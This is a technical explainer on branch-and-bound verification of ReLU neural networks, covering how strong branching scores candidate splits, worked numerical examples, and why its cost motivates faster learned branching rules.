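# Strong branching in neural network verification: its cost and its learned substitutes

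## Verifying a neural network by branch and bound

Neural network verification means proving or disproving that a network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given region. Testing individual inputs cannot prove that the condition holds, because the region usually contains infinitely many. Many of the verifiers that always reach a correct answer, given enough time, use branch and bound. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the network's output over the whole region. If that bound is too weak to show whether the condition holds, they split the problem in two and repeat the process on each part.

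A poor choice of where to split can multiply the work many times over. Strong branching, a rule from mixed-integer programming (MIP, optimisation in which some variables must take whole-number values), tries every possible split and compares the results before choosing one. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for faster rules that choose nearly as well. All of these rules work within the same search and use the same few quantities.

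### The problem and why it is hard

A network passes its input x, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a value z, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. In the networks discussed here, each hidden neuron then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(z, 0), replacing negative values with zero.

Verifiers usually begin by building the condition into the network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with a few extra layers for any combination of linear inequalities on the output. The enlarged network has a single output f(x), and the verifier tries to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region. Any x in the region with f(x) < 0 is a counterexample.

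The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier, which scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. For an image that it labels correctly, the region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. For a given wrong label, f(x) is the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. If the margin is at or above zero throughout the region, no permitted change to the pixels gives the wrong label a higher score than the correct one. A verifier can repeat this check for each wrong label or use the smallest of the margins as f(x). As ε grows, the margin's minimum over the region falls, and properties that hold or fail only narrowly are the hardest to decide.

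Without ReLUs, the output would be a linear function of the pixels, and finding its minimum would be trivial. Each pixel would be set to its upper or lower limit, according to the sign of its weight. With ReLUs, the output is generally not linear, so this method no longer works. Gradient descent may find a low output, but it cannot show that no lower one exists. Katz and others proved in 2017 that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

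The difficulty comes from ReLUs whose phase can vary within the input region. A ReLU with input z is inactive when z ≤ 0, where it outputs 0, and active when z ≥ 0, where it outputs z. It is linear within each phase. Suppose the verifier knows a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z over the region, which the literature calls intermediate bounds. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive for every input in the region, and if l ≥ 0, it is active for every input. Such a ReLU is called stable, and the verifier replaces it with a linear function with no loss. The phase can vary from input to input only if l < 0 < u, in which case the ReLU is called unstable (some papers write "ambiguous" or "unfixed").

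Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is linear again and a linear program (LP) finds the minimum. An LP minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers handle it well. But N unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of phases (Swisa and Katz, 2025, *Learning to Split*), so fifty allow up to about 10^15. Many combinations match no input, and the rest are still too many to list for a network of useful size.

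### Lower bounds from a relaxation

Branch and bound avoids checking most of those combinations individually by settling large groups of them together. It does this with a relaxation, a simpler and looser version of the problem whose minimum is never above the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, so is the true minimum, and the property holds. If the relaxed minimum is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the relaxation may be so loose that its minimum is negative even though the true one is positive.

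The usual relaxation for ReLUs follows from an exact MIP formulation. Write a for the ReLU's output and give each unstable ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, the inactive phase, and setting δ = 1 forces a = z, the active one. All the difficulty now sits in the requirement that δ be a whole number. Bunel and colleagues drop it and let δ take any value between 0 and 1. One of the two upper limits on a rises with δ and the other falls, so a can be largest where they meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting that value gives

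a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) in the plane of z and a. The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains it. Ehlers introduced this triangle to verification in 2017 in a tool named Planet. Its area is u·|l|/2, so tighter intermediate bounds shrink it quickly, and halving both l and u leaves a quarter of the area.

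A small network from Bunel and colleagues shows what the upper line buys. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The property, in the form f(x) ≥ 0, has f = 5 − a₁ − a₂. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −4 and 4, so both ReLUs are unstable. If the verifier uses only the fact that each output is at most 4, it gets f ≥ −3, which proves nothing. The upper line gives a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 4)/2 and likewise for a₂, and therefore

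f ≥ 5 − (z₁ + 4)/2 − (z₂ + 4)/2 = 1 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1,

because z₁ and z₂ always cancel. The property holds, with no split at all.

That calculation is also an instance of bound propagation, one of the two common ways to get a lower bound. The verifier works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with a straight line until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The line must lie below the ReLU if the neuron's output has a positive coefficient, and above it if the coefficient is negative. This takes a single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients in training. CROWN is a well-known method of this type.

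The other way is to give all the triangles to an LP solver at once. Bound propagation must choose a single lower line for each neuron, whereas the LP enforces both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. With the same intermediate bounds, the LP's lower bound is therefore at least as high as that of bound propagation, and often higher. The LP is also far slower, which matters when a search has to bound thousands of subproblems. Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds for each LP on a convolutional network for handwritten digits with 1,226 ReLUs, and more than two seconds on a larger version with 4,804 ReLUs.

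Both methods first need intermediate bounds, which are bounds on the input of each hidden neuron. The verifier computes them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the network's output and bounding its minimum and maximum. This requires solving two bounding problems per hidden neuron, compared with one for the real output. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that this step easily becomes the bottleneck. Verifiers therefore usually use fast bound propagation for the hidden layers and reserve the slower method for the output.

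### The search

The verifier first bounds the original problem. If the lower bound is positive, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it creates a list of open subproblems containing only the original problem and repeats the following steps.

1. Pick a subproblem from the list. Bunel and colleagues take the one with the lowest lower bound.
2. Choose an unstable ReLU in it and split. One child subproblem gets the extra constraint z ≤ 0 and the other z ≥ 0, so that the ReLU is inactive in the first and active in the second.
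3. Compute a lower bound for each child. The triangle of the chosen ReLU has collapsed to a line segment, and the new constraint may also narrow the intermediate bounds of other neurons, some of which may become stable.
4. Discard any child with a positive lower bound, since it cannot contain a counterexample, and put the others on the list.
5. Look for a counterexample, typically by running the real network on the input at which the relaxation reached its minimum. If the real output is negative, stop: the property is false. If the list is empty, stop: the property is true.

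The subproblems form a binary tree with the original problem at its root. Each child has all its parent's constraints plus one more, so its minimum cannot be lower than the parent's. If the bound computed for a child is worse than its parent's, the verifier can keep the parent's bound. The search must end because each split along a path fixes the state of one unstable ReLU, and the relaxation is exact when none remain.

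Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through a small example. The root has a lower bound of −2.1, but the input that produces this bound is a false alarm, because the real network satisfies the property there. Splitting one ReLU gives two children with bounds of −2 and −1.8, both with false alarms. Splitting each of those gives four grandchildren. Two have a bound of 0.4, which proves the property there. A third has a bound of −0.3 and another false alarm. The last has a bound of −1.4 and a real counterexample, which ends the search after seven bounds have been computed. The verifier would have needed only five if it had examined the children of the −2 subproblem first.

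The order in which a verifier visits subproblems can save time in this way when a counterexample exists. When the property is true, the verifier has to close every branch, and for a given set of splits the order doesn't change how many there are. That number depends on which ReLUs the verifier chooses to split. A split that barely moves the bounds leaves two subproblems about as hard as the original, which doubles the work below that point. A good split lets the verifier discard one or both subproblems immediately, along with every combination of phases below them.

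Swisa and Katz illustrate this with two neurons. The inputs are x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the hidden neurons receive z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is −a₁ + a₂. The question is whether the output can fall to −0.5 or below. If the verifier splits the first neuron, its inactive child has x₁ ≤ 0, which makes z₂ negative as well. Both neurons then output zero, and that half of the problem is finished. If the verifier splits the second neuron first, neither child drops out: both still contain inputs with outputs below −0.5. (The answer to the question is yes, so a verifier would soon stumble on a counterexample in either case. With a true property and hundreds of unstable ReLUs, no such accident cuts the search short.)

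Measuring how good a split is requires bounding its children, and bounding is the slow part of the loop. Strong branching and all its substitutes therefore trade off the accuracy of this measurement against the time it takes.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Instead of splitting a ReLU, a verifier can halve the input region along one dimension. This is simple to implement, and the smaller region tends to tighten the intermediate bounds in every layer, whereas a ReLU split may not tighten those in layers before the chosen neuron. Input splitting works very well on networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks with five inputs that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their verifier BaBSB, which estimates the effect of halving each dimension and picks the most promising, settled 98.4 per cent of 188 properties within an hour. Reluplex,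 an earlier tool that splits ReLUs, settled 79.3 per cent in two hours.

In the same experiment, a version of the verifier that differed only in how it chose splits, always halving the longest dimension, visited about ten times as many subproblems on a sample of 20 properties.

Splitting inputs works less well on images. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of one pixel doesn't narrow the other 783. A rule that examines every dimension also becomes slower as the number of dimensions grows. On the digit network with 1,226 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues gave each method 100 seconds on properties that a commercial MIP solver could finish in that time. BaBSB solved only a few. Their new verifier BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and ranks them with a quickly computed score, did better than the MIP solver. De Palma and colleagues conclude from these results that splitting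 ReLUs is preferable for convolutional networks of around a thousand neurons.

The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment supports it less directly than it may seem. BaBSB recomputed every intermediate bound with an LP solver, while BaBSR used estimates that take little computation, so the two differed in more than the kind of split. Four other methods that split ReLUs, including Reluplex, solved none of the properties within the time limit. Splitting ReLUs helped only when the method also chose the ReLU sensibly and needed little computation per subproblem. Which kind of split works better also depends on more than the number of inputs. On small artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs, built so that neurons in the same layer behave alike, the input-splitting methods came last.

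Developers still choose between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs in roughly the same way. The team behind PyRAT, which came third in the competition, reports splitting inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, in an account reprinted in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition's benchmarks range from ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, to image classifiers with 9,408 or more.

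Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won that competition. It also came first the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Zhang and colleagues name both it and Marabou as leading tools built on branch and bound. Marabou treats verification as a constraint satisfaction problem. It does not appear among the ranked tools of 2025 or 2026, but researchers, including Swisa and Katz, still use it to try out new splitting rules.

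## How strong branching tests and scores a split

Strong branching tests a split by making it provisionally and computing a bound for each of the two resulting subproblems. The verifier does this for every unstable ReLU in the current subproblem, turns each pair of bounds into a score, and makes the split with the highest score.

### Origin in the travelling salesman problem

The method comes from work in the 1990s on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to its start. As a MIP, the problem has one variable for each pair of cities, equal to 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. The LP relaxation lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1. Its shortest solution may use half of one connection and half of another, and its length is a lower bound on the length of every real tour. Solvers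 raise this bound with cuts, which are linear inequalities that every tour satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. When further cuts hardly raise the bound, the solver branches by picking a pair of cities and creating two subproblems, one in which the tour must use the direct connection between them and one in which it must not.

Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (1995) reported in *Finding Cuts in the TSP* that they had solved twenty previously unsolved benchmark problems, the largest with 7,397 cities. By 1998 their program had also solved a problem with 13,509 cities, using a tree of 9,539 subproblems and about ten years of processor time on a network of 48 workstations. *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 1998) describes how the program branched. Besides the usual split on a single connection, it could split on whether the tour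 enters a chosen group of cities exactly once or more often. The program chose "the most appealing" of these options, which made the tree smaller on the larger problems.

The 1998 paper does not explain how the program measured appeal, but later work credits the group with strong branching. *Lookahead Branching for Mixed Integer Programming* (Glankwamdee and Linderoth, 2006) describes the original version. For each candidate variable, the solver adds the branching constraint, runs a small fixed number of steps of the dual simplex method (a standard LP algorithm), and records how far the bound has moved. This assumes that a variable that moves the bound more than others in a few steps would also do so if the method ran to completion. *Information based branching* gives the same origin and the same limit on the number of steps.

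Full strong branching tests every variable that has a fractional value in the relaxed solution and solves each child's LP to completion. Researchers in neural network verification usually mean this version when they write "strong branching".

By 2006, commercial MIP solvers such as CPLEX and XPRESS included the method, and other researchers had applied it to nonlinear problems. One application that Glankwamdee and Linderoth mention, to quadratic programs, is close to verification. Each split in these programs settles a complementarity condition, which requires at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. A ReLU with input z and output a has this form, because a and a − z are both non-negative and at least one of them must be zero. Choosing which ReLU to split is therefore much like choosing which complementarity condition to settle.

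### The test inside a verifier

Let L be the lower bound of the current subproblem. L is negative, because otherwise the verifier would already have discarded the subproblem. Full strong branching works as follows.

1. Save the verifier's state, including the splits made so far and the intermediate bounds.
2. Take an unstable ReLU and add the constraint z ≤ 0. Update the intermediate bounds that depend on it, compute the lower bound L₀ of this inactive child, and restore the saved state.
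3. Add z ≥ 0 instead, compute the lower bound L₁ of the active child in the same way, and restore the state again.
4. Combine L₀ and L₁ into a score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other unstable ReLU, and then split the one with the highest score.

Saving and restoring matter because each trial constraint holds for only part of the subproblem. If one stayed in place, the verifier would search only the inputs on one side of that split and might declare a false property proved. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds both operations into its algorithm for this reason. Scoring K unstable ReLUs requires 2K bounds. A verifier that uses the same bounding method in the trial and in the search can keep the two bounds for the chosen split, but the others serve only to make the choice.

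Splitting a ReLU can raise a child's bound by removing that ReLU's triangle relaxation and by narrowing the intermediate bounds of other neurons. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, expect the narrowing to matter mostly in later layers, with relatively small changes in the same or earlier layers if the network was trained normally. Strong branching doesn't need to estimate these effects separately, because the children's bounds already include them.

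The trials can also yield facts that hold for the whole subproblem. If the inactive child of some ReLU has a positive bound, no counterexample can have z ≤ 0 at that neuron, so the verifier may add z ≥ 0 to the current subproblem and continue without branching. MIP solvers do the same with integer variables, and Glankwamdee and Linderoth call it bound fixing. Davis and colleagues prove a related result for when both children remain open. Every input in the subproblem belongs to at least one child, so for any other neuron, the looser of the two children's limits is valid for the parent. If a trial split gives a neuron lower limits of 0.2 in one child and 0.5 in the other, its input is at least 0.2 throughout the parent, so the neuron is stable there.

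### Turning two bounds into one score

To rank the candidates, the verifier has to reduce each pair of bounds to a single number. The simplest choice is the sum L₀ + L₁. This ranks them the same way as the sum of the gains, L₀ − L and L₁ − L, because L is the same for every candidate.

Adding the two children's gains can hide a small gain in one child behind a large gain in the other. Suppose a subproblem's bound must rise by 6 before the verifier can discard it and, for simplicity, that every later split brings the same pair of gains. With gains of 3 and 3, the search ends after 7 subproblems, counting the original. Gains of 1 and 5 have the same sum, but the search takes 15 subproblems. The child that gained only 1 is nearly as hard as its parent, and so is its own weaker child, so the tree grows deeper on that side.

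The worse-child rule avoids this by scoring each candidate with min(L₀, L₁) and taking the highest. Bunel and others used this rule to choose input dimensions, and De Palma and colleagues later used it in the last step of their branching rule, FSB. It guarantees the largest possible improvement in whichever child remains harder. However, it ignores how much the other child improves, even if the verifier can discard that child at once.

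MIP researchers have mostly settled on scores that use both gains but favour balance. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, give the two common ones. The linear score is

(1 − μ) · (smaller gain) + μ · (larger gain),

where μ is a constant between 0 and 1. Setting μ = 0 gives the worse-child rule and μ = 1/2 gives half the sum of the gains. A common recommendation is μ = 1/6, which gives the smaller gain five times the weight of the larger. Glankwamdee and Linderoth weight them four to one, following earlier experiments in which that ratio worked well on a wide range of problems.

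The product score is

max(L₀ − L, ε) · max(L₁ − L, ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number such as 10⁻⁶. For a given total, a product is largest when its two factors are equal, so it favours balance with no weight to tune. In the example above, gains of 3 and 3 score 9, while gains of 1 and 5 score 5. Without ε, every candidate with one zero gain would score zero, however large its other gain, and ε breaks these ties. *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) describes a score of this kind as the state of the art.

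These formulas can still be improved. *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (2025) adjusts the score for trends across a whole problem, such as when setting variables to 1 makes subproblems infeasible more often than setting them to 0. On a standard set of MIP benchmarks, the adjusted scores cut the mean tree size by 22 to 35 per cent among solved cases. The test was still full strong branching, so the improvement came from making better use of its results.

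In Marabou, Davis and colleagues score a split by counting the unstable ReLUs that become stable in each child, instead of comparing output bounds. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). Counts of 5 and 5 give 25/11, or about 2.3, whereas counts of 9 and 1 give 9/11, or about 0.8. The score measures how much simpler the children have become, but it does not directly measure how close either is to a proof.

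### Relative improvement and the cap at zero

Lu and Kumar designed a score around the fact that a verifier only needs to know whether a bound reaches zero. Their relative improvement is

m = (min(L₀, 0) + min(L₁, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

The numerator adds the two gains after replacing any positive child bound with zero. The largest gain that can matter in one child is −L, which takes its bound from L up to zero, so the denominator is the largest useful gain for the pair. If neither child's bound is below L, m lies between 0 and 1. It equals 0 if neither bound moves and 1 if the verifier can discard both children. (A bound of exactly zero also proves the property, which requires only f(x) ≥ 0.)

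The cap exists because a verifier gains nothing by raising a child's bound beyond zero. Whether the bound is 0.1 or 10, the child is finished and leaves the list. Without the cap, a split could score highest because one easily proved child had a bound far above zero, even if the other child made no progress. The extreme case is an infeasible child, in which no input satisfies all of the constraints. MIP solvers treat its gain as infinite, which would make an uncapped sum infinite too. With the cap, an infeasible child counts the same as any other finished child.

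A cap is convenient in verification because the target bound is always zero. In a MIP solver, the threshold for discarding a subproblem is the value of the best solution found so far, so it changes whenever the solver finds a better one.

Dividing the capped sum by −2L doesn't change how candidates rank within a single branching decision, because they all have the same parent. The division puts scores from different subproblems on one scale, which Lu and Kumar need because they use m to label training examples for a GNN.

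Even with the cap, m is a sum, so a split scores no higher for improving both children evenly while their bounds are below zero. A split that proves one child and leaves the other unchanged has m = 0.5, and so does a split that brings both children halfway to zero. The first leaves the verifier one subproblem with the full gap still to close, while the second leaves two with half the gap each. Which is easier depends on the neurons that remain.

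The balanced scores also have a weakness, which appears when a split verifies one child but doesn't improve the other. Suppose the parent has L = −0.3, splitting neuron A gives children with bounds of −0.3 and 0.1, and splitting neuron B gives −0.29 and −0.29. The worse-child rule ranks B higher because −0.29 is higher than −0.3. The product score does too, because one of A's gains is zero. But A leaves one open subproblem, while B leaves two that are almost as hard as their parent. Relative improvement gives A a score of 0.5 and B about 0.03, which is the more sensible order. The linear score with μ = 1/6 gives the same order.

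### A worked example

A network with two hidden neurons shows how the choice of score can change the choice of split. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

f = 2.2 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 0.5 · max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

Neuron 1 receives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and neuron 2 receives z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. The true minimum of f is 0.2, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. This minimum occurs at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where neuron 1 outputs 2 and neuron 2 outputs 0.

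Both outputs have negative coefficients in f, so the relaxation needs only the upper lines of the triangles, a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 and a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2. Substituting them gives

f ≥ 0.7 − 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂,

which is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals −0.3. The relaxation fails to prove the property, so L = −0.3 and the verifier has to split.

Suppose it tries neuron 1. In the active child, a₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes 1.7 − 1.25x₁ − 0.75x₂. Its minimum is still −0.3, again at x₁ = x₂ = 1. In the inactive child, a₁ = 0, and the bound becomes 1.7 − 0.25(x₁ − x₂). Its minimum is 1.2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The split therefore proves the property in the inactive child but does not improve the bound in the active one.

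Now suppose it tries neuron 2. In the active child, a₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the bound simplifies to 1.2 − x₁, with a minimum of 0.2. In the inactive child, a₂ = 0 and the bound is 1.2 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂), whose minimum is also 0.2. Both minimums are positive, so splitting on neuron 2 completes the proof.

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bounds of the inactive and active children | 1.2 and −0.3 | 0.2 and 0.2 | |
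| Uncapped sum of bounds | 0.9 | 0.4 | Neuron 1 |
| Worse child | −0.3 | 0.2 | Neuron 2 |
| Linear score, μ = 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Neuron 2 |
| Product of gains, ε = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Neuron 2 |
| Relative improvement m | 0.5 | 1 | Neuron 2 |

Only the uncapped sum makes the wrong choice, because it counts the inactive child's full bound of 1.2, although everything above zero is surplus. The verifier would then have to split neuron 2 in the remaining child, examining five subproblems, including the original, instead of three. The linear score makes the same mistake if μ is greater than 1/3, because neuron 1 scores 1.5μ and neuron 2 scores 0.5 for any μ. Counting newly stable neurons, as Davis and colleagues do in Marabou, would produce a tie, because splitting either neuron leaves the other's input ranging from −2 to 2.

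Neuron 1 was a poor choice because the relaxed solution already gives it the correct output. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the relaxation sets a₁ = 2, the neuron's true output. It sets a₂ = 1 where the true output is 0, and multiplying that error by 0.5 accounts for the whole difference between −0.3 and 0.2. Making neuron 1 active doesn't exclude this solution, so the active child's bound cannot rise. Whenever the relaxed solution gives a neuron its correct output, one child still contains that solution, and that child's bound stays the same unless narrower intermediate bounds elsewhere exclude the solution.

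A MIP solver would not have tested neuron 1, because full strong branching in MIP tests only variables whose relaxed values are fractional. In the exact formulation, the relaxed solution sets the phase variable δ to 1 for neuron 1 and to 0.5 for neuron 2. Testing only fractional variables is usually sensible, but Dey and colleagues construct a class of problems where any tree that splits only those variables is exponentially larger than one that sometimes splits a variable whose relaxed value is already whole. A verifier that tests every unstable ReLU keeps such splits among its candidates, although the product and worse-child scores will tend to rank them low.

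### The score covers only one split

Strong branching greedily picks the split with the best immediate result, without considering which splits will be available afterwards. Suppose L = −0.6, and splitting neuron A raises L to −0.3 in both children, while splitting B raises it only to −0.4. The relative improvement is 0.5 for A and 0.33 for B, so the verifier splits A. But if each of B's children needs one more split to finish the proof, and each of A's children needs two more levels of splits, choosing B would have led to a tree of 7 subproblems, while choosing A leads to one of 15. Davis and colleagues argue that such effects matter most near the top of the tree, and some rules account for them by testing two splits in succession.

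Dey and colleagues measured how much this limitation enlarges the search tree in MIP. They computed the smallest possible tree for a range of problems, including lot-sizing, packing and covering, and compared it with the tree from full strong branching. On every type of problem they tried, strong branching's tree was within a factor of two of the smallest. They also proved a bound for vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a graph so that every edge touches at least one of them. If Γ is the difference between the true optimum and the relaxed one, and n is the number of points, strong branching with the product score needs at most 2^(2Γ+2) subproblems plus a term proportional to n. Some graphs require 2^(2Γ+1) − 1 subproblems under any branching rule, so no other rule could have a much better guarantee.

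These results make strong branching a reasonable standard for other rules to imitate, but they don't establish how good it is for neural networks. Dey and colleagues found the smallest tree with a method whose running time grows as 3ⁿ with the number n of binary variables, so it is practical only for small problems and far too slow for a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs. The factor of two also comes from problems with exact LP bounds, and many verifiers use looser ones.

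### When a child's bound falls below its parent's

All of these scores rest on the assumption that a split cannot make a bound worse. Lu and Kumar state that each child's bound is at least as high as its parent's, and De Palma and colleagues describe this as guaranteed. This is true for an LP relaxation, because a split only adds constraints, as long as the child's intermediate bounds are no looser than the parent's.

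Davis and colleagues point out that tighter intermediate bounds can produce a looser result in bound propagation with CROWN, and with alpha-CROWN, a version that also optimises the relaxation's slopes. CROWN chooses the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line from the limits l and u on the neuron's input z. If u is at least as large as |l|, the slope is 1 and the lower bound on the output a is z. Otherwise the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. A split elsewhere in the network can switch the slope by narrowing these limits.

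If a neuron's output a has a coefficient of 1 in f, and its input z has limits l = −3 and u = 2, CROWN uses a ≥ 0 because 3 is greater than 2. The neuron then contributes at least 0 to f. If splitting an earlier neuron raises l to −1.5 in one child, CROWN switches to a ≥ z, which allows a contribution as low as −1.5. The child's true minimum is no lower than its parent's, because the child covers fewer inputs, but this part of the computed bound has dropped by 1.5. An LP would have avoided the drop by keeping both lower lines.

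When a child's computed bound is lower than its parent's, the search can keep the parent's bound, and the scores need the same correction. Suppose a parent with L = −0.3 has one child with a computed bound of −0.6 and another with 0.2. The formula for m gives (−0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/0.6 = 0, the score of a split that achieves nothing, even though the verifier can discard the second child. Replacing −0.6 with the parent's −0.3 gives m = 0.5. If the first child's computed bound were below −0.6, the uncorrected score would be negative.

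The correction keeps m between 0 and 1 but does not make the ranking fully reliable. Some children that appear to gain nothing would have had a higher bound if CROWN had kept its earlier slopes, so their splits score too low. Davis and colleagues used the trial splits to fix the phases of other neurons in Marabou but not in alpha-beta-CROWN, where the tighter limits could switch the slopes and loosen the bounds.

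## What it costs to test every split

Full strong branching bounds two children for every unstable ReLU before it makes a single split. With K unstable ReLUs and t seconds per bound, one decision takes

2 × K × t

seconds, plus the time for any intermediate bounds that the verifier recomputes during the trials. The verifier pays this price again for every subproblem that it splits. The price falls only slowly as the search goes deeper, because each split fixes one ReLU directly and perhaps a few others, out of hundreds or thousands.

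### The price of one decision

Lu and Kumar published enough timings to estimate this cost for real networks. They verified three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and bounded each child with an LP solver. The smallest network, Base, has 3,172 ReLUs, of which about 1,300 were unstable in a typical subproblem. Each split has two children and one LP took about 1.1 seconds on average, so testing every split once would take 2 × 1,300 × 1.1 = 2,860 seconds, or 48 minutes. BaBSR, which chooses its splits with a quick estimate, needed 545 seconds on average to settle a whole property from the easiest group on that network, about a fifth of the time strong branching would need to choose its first split.

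Lu and Kumar tested only about 140 of the 1,300 candidates when they generated training examples for their GNN, and this took roughly 200 seconds per example. That is 0.7 seconds for each of the 280 LPs, and at that rate, testing all 1,300 candidates would take 31 minutes. The gap between the two rates may reflect how busy the machine was. They ran 16 properties in parallel on 16 processor cores, and warn that the LP solver's speed depends on how many cores are in use.

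| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds per LP | One full decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, handwritten digits | 1,226 | 480 | 0.28 | 4.5 minutes |
| Base, CIFAR-10 | 3,172 | 1,300 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 31 to 48 minutes |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | 2,600 (assumed) | 4.9 | 7 hours |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 6,756 | 2,800 (assumed) | 9.6 | 15 hours |

The digit network's LP time comes from a similar calculation, with 80 candidates tested in about 45 seconds. The counts for Wide and Deep assume that 41 per cent of ReLUs are unstable, as on the CIFAR-10 Base network, so their last column is only a rough guide. Still, Lu and Kumar chose the properties for those two networks with a limit of two hours per property, and strong branching would take several times that long to make its first decision.

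Testing every split takes longer on larger networks because there are more candidates and each LP takes longer to solve. LP time also depends on more than network size. Deep has only 8 per cent more ReLUs than Wide, but its LPs take about twice as long.

### Splits in early layers cost more

The formula 2 × K × t covers only the bounds on the network's output. A split can also change the intermediate bounds of every neuron in later layers, and updating them takes two bound computations per neuron. De Palma and colleagues point out that on medium-sized convolutional networks, a split in the first layer can require thousands of these computations for each subproblem.

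The CIFAR-10 Base network has three hidden layers, with 2,048, 1,024 and 100 neurons. A first-layer split may need new lower and upper bounds for all 1,124 neurons in the later hidden layers, which makes 2,248 intermediate bounds in each child. A second-layer split may need 200, and a third-layer split needs none. On Deep, which has five hidden layers, a first-layer split may need 9,416. Testing 1,000 first-layer ReLUs on Base could therefore require 4.5 million intermediate bounds in addition to the 2,000 output bounds. Computing that many intermediate bounds one at a time, at a millisecond each, would take 75 minutes.

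De Palma and colleagues changed BaBSR's score to favour splits that help both children. On Deep, the new score reduced the average number of subproblems from 15,443 to 13,573 but raised the average time from 234 to 256 seconds. It tended to pick ReLUs in earlier layers, so each split required computing more intermediate bounds.

A verifier can instead compute intermediate bounds once, for the original problem, and keep them throughout the search. In another of their experiments, this nearly tripled the number of subproblems on Wide, from 15,750 to 43,953, yet the average time fell slightly, from 248 to 230 seconds. Strong branching would save much more time, because it would otherwise recompute these bounds for every candidate. But it would then score a ReLU too low if splitting it helps mainly by stabilising neurons in later layers.

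### How much smaller the tree has to be

A better choice of splits can repay a slow decision if it makes the tree small enough. The total time is roughly

number of splits × (time to choose the split + time to bound its children).

Suppose a cheap rule needs S₁ splits and takes c seconds to choose each one. Its total is S₁ × (c + 2t), where t now includes any intermediate bounds. Strong branching needs S₂ splits at 2Kt seconds each. It has no separate bounding cost, because the children of the chosen split are among those it has already bounded. Strong branching is therefore faster only if

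S₁ / S₂ > 2Kt / (c + 2t).

When c is small compared with 2t, the right-hand side is K, so strong branching has to reduce the number of splits by a factor equal to the number of candidates, or about 1,300 on the CIFAR-10 Base network. In a tree where every path has the same length, that means removing more than ten levels, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Strong branching therefore cannot beat the faster rule on any property that rule settles in fewer than K splits, even if strong branching needs only one split. Lu and Kumar sorted their Base properties into three groups by how long BaBSR took to solve them. Leaving out timeouts, BaBSR needed on average about 580 branches in the easy group, 1,400 in the medium group and 2,500 in the hard group. Even if every branch was a split, strong branching could make no decisions with the same amount of computation on an average easy property, and only one on an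 average medium or hard property.

The reductions seen so far are far smaller. A GNN trained to imitate strong branching, which takes 0.02 seconds per decision on this network, needed 50 to 60 per cent fewer branches than BaBSR. Strong branching might do better than its imitator, but it would have to do several hundred times better to make up for the extra time it spends on each decision.

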